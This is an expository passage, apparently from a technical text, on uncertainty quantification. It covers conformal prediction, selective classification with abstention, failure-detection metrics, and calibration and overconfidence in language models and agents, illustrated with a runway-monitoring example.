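1. Let S be the score of the new image's right label. The set contains that label exactly when S is at most q.
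2. Put S together with the 999 held-out scores. Because every order is equally likely, S is equally likely to be the smallest of the 1,000 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
3. S is at most the 900th smallest held-out score exactly when it is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000.
4. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%.

In general,

$$P(\text{the set contains the right label}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

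and rounding k up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the probability. Tied scores can only raise it further. No step depends on how accurate or well calibrated the network is. In the words of the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method works "without any assumptions at all on the model". The vendor must not reuse training images, though, because the network has already fitted their labels and their scores would be too low.

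The number of held-out images limits how low an error rate a vendor can usefully offer. If α is below 1/(n + 1), then k is larger than n, no held-out score is high enough to serve as the threshold, and every set has to contain all the labels. With 999 images, the lowest useful error rate is 0.1%. To offer an error rate of one in 100,000, the vendor would need at least 99,999 labelled held-out images.

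The 90% is also an average over all the held-out samples the vendor might have drawn. Once the vendor has drawn one sample and fixed the threshold, set coverage has a definite value that may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution, which for 999 images and an error rate of 10% is a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 100. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

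$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1001}} \approx 0.0095$$

or about 1 percentage point. An authority that wants at least 90% from this particular vendor could ask for a stricter threshold. With the 916th smallest score instead of the 900th, more than 95% of possible held-out samples would give a set coverage of 90% or better.

### The score determines how useful the sets are

The guarantee holds even for a worthless score. If a vendor replaces the network with a random number generator that gives every label of every image a score between 0 and 1, the threshold will be about 0.9, and each label, including the right one, will enter the set about 90% of the time. The controller will see both labels on about 81% of images, one label on 18% and none on 1%, and will learn nothing from any of them. A vendor who reports only set coverage has therefore shown very little about the network. The size of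 the sets also matters, as does whether the large ones go to the hard images.

Using one minus the softmax value as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates these sets tend to contain the right label too rarely on hard groups of inputs and too often on easy ones. *Adaptive prediction sets* reduce this problem by using all the softmax values. The score of a label is the sum of the values from the most likely label down to and including that label. If a network gives "aircraft" 0.50, "vehicle" 0.30, "animal" 0.15 and "clear" 0.05, the score of "animal" is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, the method adds labels in order until their values sum to at least 0.9, so the set is aircraft, vehicle and animal.

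Both scores still depend on the softmax values. In the example from Akhavan Attar and colleagues, the network confidently mislabelled a CIFAR-100 picture. At almost any threshold, the prediction set for that picture would contain a single label, although it would need at least 27 to include the correct one.

The same procedure works for networks that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle. The score can be the absolute error divided by any uncertainty estimate u(x), such as the spread of a deep ensemble. If q is the threshold, the prediction set is the interval of values within q·u(x) of the network's estimate. The uncertainty estimates discussed earlier can all be used as u(x), even though few of them have a reliable scale of their own.

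### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose 90% of the images are easy and 10% are hard. If the prediction sets contain the correct label for 98% of the easy images and 18% of the hard ones, average coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, as guaranteed. If the hard images are the ones taken at night, the sets omit the correct label for 82% of night images.

High overall coverage can also hide errors on a rare label. The earlier network that always returned "clear" would have a set coverage of 99%, although it misses every vehicle.

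The stated error rate also may not hold for the sets a controller acts on. A set with both labels is never wrong, so if half of all images get both labels and half get one, the one-label sets can be wrong 20% of the time while average coverage stays at 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes and for groups such as night images, and reporting the lowest figure.

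A guarantee for each individual image would be better, but in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no method can usefully provide one without further assumptions. The basic result, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, applies to numerical answers and inputs that vary continuously. Any method that reaches the chosen rate at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data, must return intervals of infinite average length. The held-out data contain no other example of exactly the same input, so nothing rules out that the right answer behaves differently there than it does nearby.

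Some methods satisfy the condition but are useless. In the runway example, a system could ignore the camera and return both labels with a probability of 90% and an empty set otherwise. Its set would then contain the right label with a probability of 90% on every image.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker demand, that the rate hold in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all inputs. There is a simple way to achieve this. If sets miss the right answer with an overall probability of at most αδ, then for any group G of that size

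$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P(\text{miss and in } G) = P(\text{in } G)\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{in } G) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\text{miss} \mid \text{in } G)$$

so the miss rate within the group is at most α. For 95% in every group of at least 10%, the vendor has to aim for 99.5% overall, which makes the intervals much wider. Their main theorem shows that essentially no method can do better than this. The groups include every conceivable collection of inputs, however odd, and that is what makes the demand so expensive. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), many recent methods aim for more than the average guarantee, but these limits still apply to them.

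### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the authority names the groups in advance, such as day and night, the vendor can sort the held-out images into those groups and run the whole procedure separately for each, with its own threshold. The proof then applies within each group, but every group needs enough images of its own.

Separate thresholds for each label work similarly, but the right label of a new image is unknown, so the system tests each label against its own threshold and keeps those that pass. To guarantee that sets contain "occupied" on 99% of the images that show an occupied runway, the vendor needs at least 99 held-out images of an occupied runway. If one image in 100 shows an occupied runway, a test set of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. The threshold is then the worst score among those 100, so a single mislabelled image could put "occupied" in nearly every set.

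Groups may also overlap, since an image can be taken both at night and in rain. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a slightly stricter threshold for every group and then applying the loosest threshold among the groups each image belongs to. The prediction sets stay reasonably small as long as the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of held-out images.

A guarantee for "images similar to this one" can be too demanding. If similarity means distance between pixel values, the groups are balls in a space with one dimension for each pixel. For continuous data and a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, Barber and colleagues prove that balls are no easier to guarantee than arbitrary groups once the number of dimensions exceeds twice the number of images. With 10,000 images, a picture of 150 by 150 pixels is over that limit. The authority is better off with guarantees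 for a short list of conditions that matter for landings.

### When conditions change

A snowy image in January is not exchangeable with held-out images from July, so the ordinary guarantee does not apply to it. Several versions of the method do not assume exchangeability, but each has other requirements.

Weighted conformal prediction handles covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the right label for any given image does not. Each held-out score gets a weight w(x), the frequency of images like x in use divided by their frequency in the held-out data. The threshold is the smallest score for which the held-out scores at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight, including the new image's weight. For example, if 10% of the held-out images but 40% of winter images are from night-time, each night image gets a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of 2/3. If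 these weights are right, the guarantee holds in full again.

The weights are easy to find when the vendor knows how the mix has changed, as with the hours of darkness. They don't help if the held-out data contain no snow, because no held-out score is relevant to a snowy image. With correct weights, the snowy image itself would hold almost all the weight, so the threshold would become infinite and the set would rightly contain both labels. A vendor who estimates the weights from the same summer images is unlikely to get this result.

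Another version, often called conformal prediction beyond exchangeability, is for gradual drift. The vendor fixes the weights in advance, usually giving more weight to recent images. Let ε_i be the total variation distance between the source of held-out image i and the source of the new one, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Angelopoulos and Bates state the bound as

$$P(\text{the set contains the right label}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

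where the weights w̃_i add up to slightly less than 1. If every distance is 0.03, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 84%. If every distance is 0.5, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. Nobody knows these distances in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates tried a window of recent data on a weather forecasting task with an abrupt change in the data. It recovered quickly, while a threshold based on all past data did not, but they could not state a formal bound for it.

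*Adaptive* conformal inference corrects itself as it goes along. After each image, the system changes its working error rate α_t:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here e_t is 1 if the last set missed the right label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working error rate, which makes the next set larger. Adding up the steps over T images gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

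The working rate can move only slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the sets contain every label and cannot miss, and at 1 they are empty and always miss. With γ at 0.01, the share of misses over 10,000 images is therefore within about 1 percentage point of the target, however the weather changes. This is only a long-run average, so overly cautious sets in February can offset a week with too many misses in January. The system must also receive the correct label after every image.

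| Version | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | New images exchangeable with the held-out ones | The chosen rate, on average |
| Weighted | Known change in the mix of images, unchanged labels | The chosen rate, on average |
| Beyond exchangeability | A limit on how far the source has moved | The chosen rate minus a penalty |
| Adaptive | The right label after each image | The chosen rate over a long period |

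For the runway, the last two versions mean that somebody has to keep labelling images after the system goes into service.

### Controlling other kinds of error

A set either contains the right label or misses it, but some mistakes come in degrees. A network that marks the pixels of a tumour can miss 2% of them or 60%. *Conformal risk control* limits the average of such a loss. The loss must have a maximum B, and it must never increase as the network's output becomes more inclusive. With n held-out cases, the vendor chooses the least inclusive threshold whose average held-out loss is at most

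$$\alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, a target of 0.1 and 1,000 cases, this comes to 0.0991, so the correction is tiny.

*Learn then Test* also handles losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. For each candidate threshold, the vendor tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above α, and keeps the threshold only if the test rejects this hypothesis. Running more tests makes a lucky result more likely, so the vendor has to correct for the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the remaining thresholds then have an error rate of at most α. The method can also control several error rates at once, such as false alarms from a detector of unfamiliar inputs together with set coverage on the images it lets through.

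A conformal threshold alone can limit a detector's false alarms. The vendor computes the detector's scores on familiar images and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of them raise an alarm. This does not guarantee that the detector catches any particular share of unfamiliar images. In an example by Angelopoulos and Bates, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 10% caught 70% of abusive comments.

### When to abstain

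A controller who gets a set with both labels has in effect received no answer. It may be simpler to let the network return one label or none, and to guarantee an error rate for the labels it does return. Researchers call this selective prediction or classification with a reject option.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, trace work on abstention back to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. The classic approach, Chow's rule, compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of d. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected loss is 1 − p, so the network should answer when p is at least 1 − d.

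Unequal costs give a separate threshold for each label. Take the earlier losses of 100 for clearing a landing on an occupied runway and 1 for sending an aircraft around needlessly. Let a look out of the window cost 0.1, and let p be the probability that the runway is occupied:

| Action | Expected loss | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on "clear" | 100p | p is below 0.001 |
| Look out of the window | 0.1 | p is between 0.001 and 0.9 |
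| Rely on "occupied" | 1 − p | p is above 0.9 |

Chow's rule requires true probabilities, so it works only if the network is calibrated, here at values as small as 0.001. It also requires the costs, which Geifman and El-Yaniv argue nobody can specify sensibly in many applications, such as an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead fix an acceptable error rate and let the network answer as often as that rate allows.

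The risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off by plotting a network's error rate on the images it answers against the fraction of images it answers. Network B's error rate is 2% if it answers every image and about 0.1% if it answers 95% of them. Network A returns the same confidence for every image, so its curve is flat at 2%. The confidence score only has to rank the images well, because rescaling it without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged.

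### A guaranteed error rate among the answers

A vendor could read a threshold off this curve, but the error rate at that point comes from a limited sample, and the vendor has picked the point because it looked good. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for both problems:

1. Sort m held-out images by confidence and choose a target error rate and a small probability of failure δ.
2. Try the confidence of the middle image as a threshold, and count the answers above it and the errors among them.
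3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate. If r of the N answers are wrong, b is the error rate at which r or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ′:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{N}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{N-j} = \delta'$$

4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold in order to answer more images. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

Halving takes about log₂ m steps, so setting δ′ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ keeps the total probability of failure below δ.

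Network B made 10 errors in its 9,500 most confident answers, an observed rate of about 0.1%. With 10,000 images, the search takes 14 steps. If it tries this threshold at one of those steps and δ is 0.001, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%. The vendor can promise an error rate of at most about 0.3%, three times the observed rate, with 99.9% confidence. This promise applies to the threshold the vendor chose, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over the thresholds that different held-out samples would have produced.

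Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using about 25,000 images to choose the threshold and another 25,000 to check it. Their headline result is an error rate of 2% while answering 59% of images. In that test, an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five most likely. When only the top label counted, the network could answer far fewer images:

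| Guaranteed error rate | Answer rate, top label only | Answer rate, five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 38% |
| 2% | 26% | 59% |
| 5% | 49% | 88% |
| 10% | 65% | not reported |

In every row, the error rate on the second half of the images stayed below the guaranteed bound. Plain softmax confidence ranked the images better than Monte Carlo dropout. When the network answered for 60% of the images and only its top label counted, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout.

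As with prediction sets, a low overall error rate can conceal a high rate of dangerous mistakes. If all 10 of network B's confident errors were missed vehicles, and the test set had only 100 images of an occupied runway, the network would miss the vehicle in one of every ten such images despite its 0.1% error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv name separate control of false positives and false negatives as future work. The vendor can approximate it by running the procedure only on images that the network labels "clear", which limits how often a "clear" that reaches the controller is wrong. This guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, so, like the other guarantees, it no longer holds in snow.

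### The Trust Score

Since any score can rank the answers, researchers have looked for better ones than softmax confidence. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) propose a "trust score" that compares the network with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple method that gives an image the label of the most similar training examples:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

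Suppose the network labels an image "clear", and the image is at distance 4 from the "clear" training images and 12 from the "occupied" ones. The score is 12/4 = 3, so the training images support the label. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 1/3, and the controller should treat the label as suspect even if the softmax confidence were 0.99.

Jiang and colleagues report that high scores identified correct predictions, and low scores incorrect ones, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. They also prove, under mild assumptions about the data, that when an example's score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier.

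Despite its name, the score ranks individual answers and does not measure how trustworthy a network is. It has no upper limit and is not a probability, so like any other ranking score it needs a threshold chosen using held-out data. Because it is a ratio, it also does not reflect the overall size of the distances. A snowy image at distances of 400 and 1,200 would get the same score of 3 as the familiar image at 4 and 12.

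### Comparing ranking scores

Many papers claim to have beaten softmax confidence, but they use different tests. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that four research communities were working on the same problem with separate metrics and baselines. Some measured only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. This can favour a method that makes the classifier worse, because the additional mistakes may be easy to spot. Researchers studying unfamiliar inputs rated scores by how well they detected a change in the images, whether or not the network made mistakes on them.

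Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a common measure. It is the error rate among the answers given, averaged over all answer rates, so a more accurate classifier and a better ranking both tend to lower it. They used it to compare scores from all four communities, though not the Trust Score, on six main data sets, including images of wild animals and of tissue samples. The tests included corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

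None of the proposed methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Softmax confidence, either from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on all ordinary test images and all shifts except new classes. ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to predict the softmax value of the right label, did worse than plain softmax on the wild animal images, with an AURC of 0.143 compared with 0.062. It did better than plain softmax on the tissue samples, so the ranking of methods again depends on the data.

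The Mahalanobis distance, which developers use to detect unfamiliar inputs, shows a similar pattern when combined with a Vision Transformer:

| AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet photographs, new subtypes of known classes | 105 | 159 |
| House numbers, digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |

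Softmax has the best figures in the first three rows, but its figure on CIFAR-100 is almost five times as high on corrupted images as on ordinary ones. Even the best available ranking does not keep the error rate down when conditions get worse.

Some earlier comparisons may also have underrated softmax because of rounding. Computers usually store these values with 32 bits, which rounds a softmax value very close to 1 to exactly 1. All such images then share the highest confidence, including the ones the network got wrong. This affected 82% of the images for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. Storing the logits with 64 bits cut the AURC from 0.0035 to 0.0010 without changing the network. Jaeger and colleagues suggest using either 64 bits or a higher temperature before the softmax.

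Two years later, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, several of the same researchers show that AURC, which they had recommended, gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). AURC uses the number of errors divided by the number of images the network answers. If the network's most confident answer is wrong, this error rate is 100% when it answers only that image. They propose dividing by the number of all images instead, which gives the share of images that lead to an undetected error. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve).

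A case with 10 answers, one of them wrong, shows the difference:

| Rank of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the mistake from first place to second lowers the AURC by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. Each one-place move lowers the AUGRC by 0.01. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six data sets and report that using the AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of them. Comparisons based on the AURC, including the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, may therefore give different results with the AUGRC.

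The authority needs neither area to approve a single system, because both average over thresholds that the runway system will never use, such as one at which it answers a tenth of all images. Traub and colleagues agree that for a system in use, the informative figure is the error rate among its answers at the chosen threshold. The authority would want that rate and the answer rate, separately for "clear" and "occupied" and for day and night, measured on images that the vendor did not use to set the threshold.

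## Uncertainty in language models and agents

Prediction sets and abstention thresholds suit the runway network because it has only two labels and a tester can look up which one is right. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text. If an inspector asks one when the airport last resurfaced its runway, it could give the same answer as "2016", "In 2016" or "The airport resurfaced it in 2016".

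A question may also have no single right answer. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a data set of Google queries, are similarly ambiguous. To measure calibration on such questions, a tester first has to decide which answers count as right.

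### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, based on the question x and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole answer with tokens w₁ to w_L is the product of these:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(w_i \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

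This product mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. If a model splits its probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among the three wordings above, no wording has a probability above 0.5, even though all three give the same year.

Longer answers also get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of twenty tokens has 0.12. Engineers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models (LLMs), points out that the geometric mean reduces the effect of length without removing it.

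Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. The answer is a single letter, so the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D can be used like a classifier's.

### Asking the model about its own answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The paper then turns open questions into true/false ones:

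1. The model writes an answer to the question.
2. A new prompt repeats the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is true.
3. The probability of the token "True" serves as the confidence, called P(True).

The wording of the original answer matters much less here, because the model only has to choose between "True" and "False". The paper reports encouraging results for P(True) on a wide range of tasks. It also describes models trained to estimate, before answering, the probability that they know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". These estimates partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated on them.

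A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, as in "2016, 80% confident". This works with any chatbot, because it needs no access to the token probabilities. However, the "80" is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the softmax formula does not tie it to how often such answers are right. A model can also use words such as "perhaps" or "most likely", but Kirchhof and colleagues note that developers then have to make sure readers understand those words as intended.

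### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

A model can also answer the same question several times, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. If the question has one right answer and the model gives a different answer each time, most of its answers must be wrong. One-word answers are easy to compare, but full sentences can again differ in wording while meaning the same thing.

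Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by sorting the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

1. Sample several answers to the question. The paper mostly used ten.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with a language model or a tool built for the purpose, and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other.
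3. Compute the share of answers in each cluster.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, just as for a list of label probabilities.

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version also uses the answers' token probabilities and performs about equally well.

Suppose the inspector's question produces "2016" four times, "In 2016" twice, "The airport resurfaced it in 2016" once, "2011" twice and "It was 2019" once. These five wordings have three meanings, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The inspector then asks which country the airport is in and gets ten differently worded sentences that all name Portugal.

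| Question | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Year of resurfacing | 2.12 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Country | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

Going by the wordings, the answer about the country looks more doubtful. Semantic entropy puts the two questions in the right order.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, biology, mathematical word problems and other questions, with models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal values. These models are now several generations old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may be different today.

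One method for checking longer texts splits a passage into factual claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and measures the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

The clustering can wrongly separate compatible answers. When one sampled answer dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and two others dated it to 1 October 1998, the method put the less specific answer in a separate cluster and wrongly reported uncertainty.

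A more serious limitation is that the method only detects errors that vary from sample to sample. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy would flag this. They also asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and the model always answered 2 or 3. All ten answers are wrong, but their entropy is at most 1 bit, less than for the runway question.

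All the samples also come from one set of weights, so unlike an ensemble, they can't show whether differently trained networks would disagree.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text by minimizing the log loss. Kalai and colleagues show that if a pretrained model assigns too much or too little probability in total to the texts it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss. Pretraining therefore tends to remove this kind of miscalibration. In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, whether or not the model's probabilities match any frequency.

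OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes two plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the plots cover only the probabilities of the four answer letters. In 2026, researchers measured much larger calibration gaps in the confidence that newer models state about long tasks.

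Good calibration after pretraining does not prevent false statements. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

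Calibration here means that the model's probabilities for texts match how often those texts occur. A program that looks up a few facts in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not be calibrated in this sense. A finished product can therefore avoid false statements, and Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist largely because of how people grade language models.

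### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under this rule an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined were graded this way, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

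The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The expected score is therefore positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only above the stated threshold. This is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 1 − t.

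| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Ordinary grading gives them 60 and 64 points, so the guessing model ranks higher. With a threshold of 0.75, the abstaining model still scores 60, but the guessing model loses 3 points for each of its 36 mistakes and scores −44.

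A tester can also ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It does not require the model to state probabilities or the tester to interpret the many ways a sentence can express doubt.

The algebra is sound, but the claim that grading causes models to keep guessing is an argument about incentives. The paper does not test whether a model trained under the new scoring makes fewer false statements. Three levels of credit are also crude, as the paper acknowledges, because a slightly wrong date and an invented medical dose would lose the same number of points. For the airport, the authority would have to set the threshold according to the harm a wrong answer could do.

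### Confidence over many steps

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, that takes many steps towards a goal. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

An agent's steps depend on one another, because each builds on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each fails in 1% of runs. The task succeeds 99% of the time if every step fails in the same runs, but only 80% of the time if no two steps fail in the same run. A confidence of 0.99 at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

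Lin and colleagues construct an even sharper example with two steps and one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each, and multiplying them gives 0.25. But if both steps need heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. For any two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

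$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When failures tend to occur together, ρ is positive and the simple product of the step success rates underestimates the chance that a run is still free of failures. Lin and colleagues observed this in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts through text commands. In both models they tested, the product was too low except in the first few steps. This kind of dependence therefore cannot explain why agents are overconfident.

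The probability that an agent completes every step of a task is the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Measuring these probabilities takes a lot of data, because only runs with no earlier failure provide data on later steps. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 runs are left after 50 steps.

Many tasks also allow an agent to recover from a mistake, or to succeed in several different ways, so it is unclear what a "right" step is. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the confidence at step t as an estimate of the probability that the whole run will succeed:

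$$c_t \approx P(\text{success} \mid \text{everything that has happened up to step } t)$$

A tester can check an agent's stated confidence against the final outcome without grading individual steps. Lin and colleagues recommend checking it separately at several points in the run, because pooling the results can hide overconfidence late in long runs. In their experiments, with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

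### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents' estimates of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. After one agent had written a change, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not run it. In another condition, an agent estimated the probability of success before any agent had attempted the task.

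| Model | Tasks solved | Average stated probability, after | AUROC, after | AUROC, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates hardly separated successes from failures. The estimates made before the attempt look slightly better, perhaps because seeing plausible code raises a model's confidence, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. All three models now have successors, so the figures may not hold for the latest ones.

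Platt scaling reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the AUROC was 0.58, so the rescaled estimates must lie close to 35% for most tasks and are about as uninformative as network A's constant 0.98. Even perfectly calibrated estimates would have an ECE of around 0.04 by chance on 100 new tasks, so 0.01 suggests that Kaddour and colleagues fitted the scaling and measured the ECE on the same tasks.

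Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction lowered the GPT model's estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount, so it added no information about which changes worked.

Agreement between models was no more reliable. Before the attempt, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

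In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence also exceeded the success rate with all three methods tested, but was still useful for ranking. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen rather than criticise it.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that the timing of a confidence estimate makes a large difference. Compared with its average over the first 70% of a run, an agent's stated confidence at the last step was 15 points higher in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points lower in the others. The paper attributes this to agents often switching to a different line of search, so that their early confidence refers to a path they later abandon. Last-step confidence can help a person decide whether to accept a finished answer, but it comes too late to save the time spent on a failed run or to prevent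 damage done along the way.

### When the agent can ask

Unlike the runway network, an agent can ask its user for more information. If the inspector tells it to "clean up the old runway records", it may be unclear whether to delete them or archive them. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this with a sum over the possible tasks t that the user might have in mind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

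The spread in P(t | x) comes from what the user left out, so it would remain even with unlimited training data. It looks aleatoric given only the user's words, but epistemic if we consider that a follow-up question could remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two labels lose their meaning in a conversation, since which one applies depends on whether the agent will ask another question.

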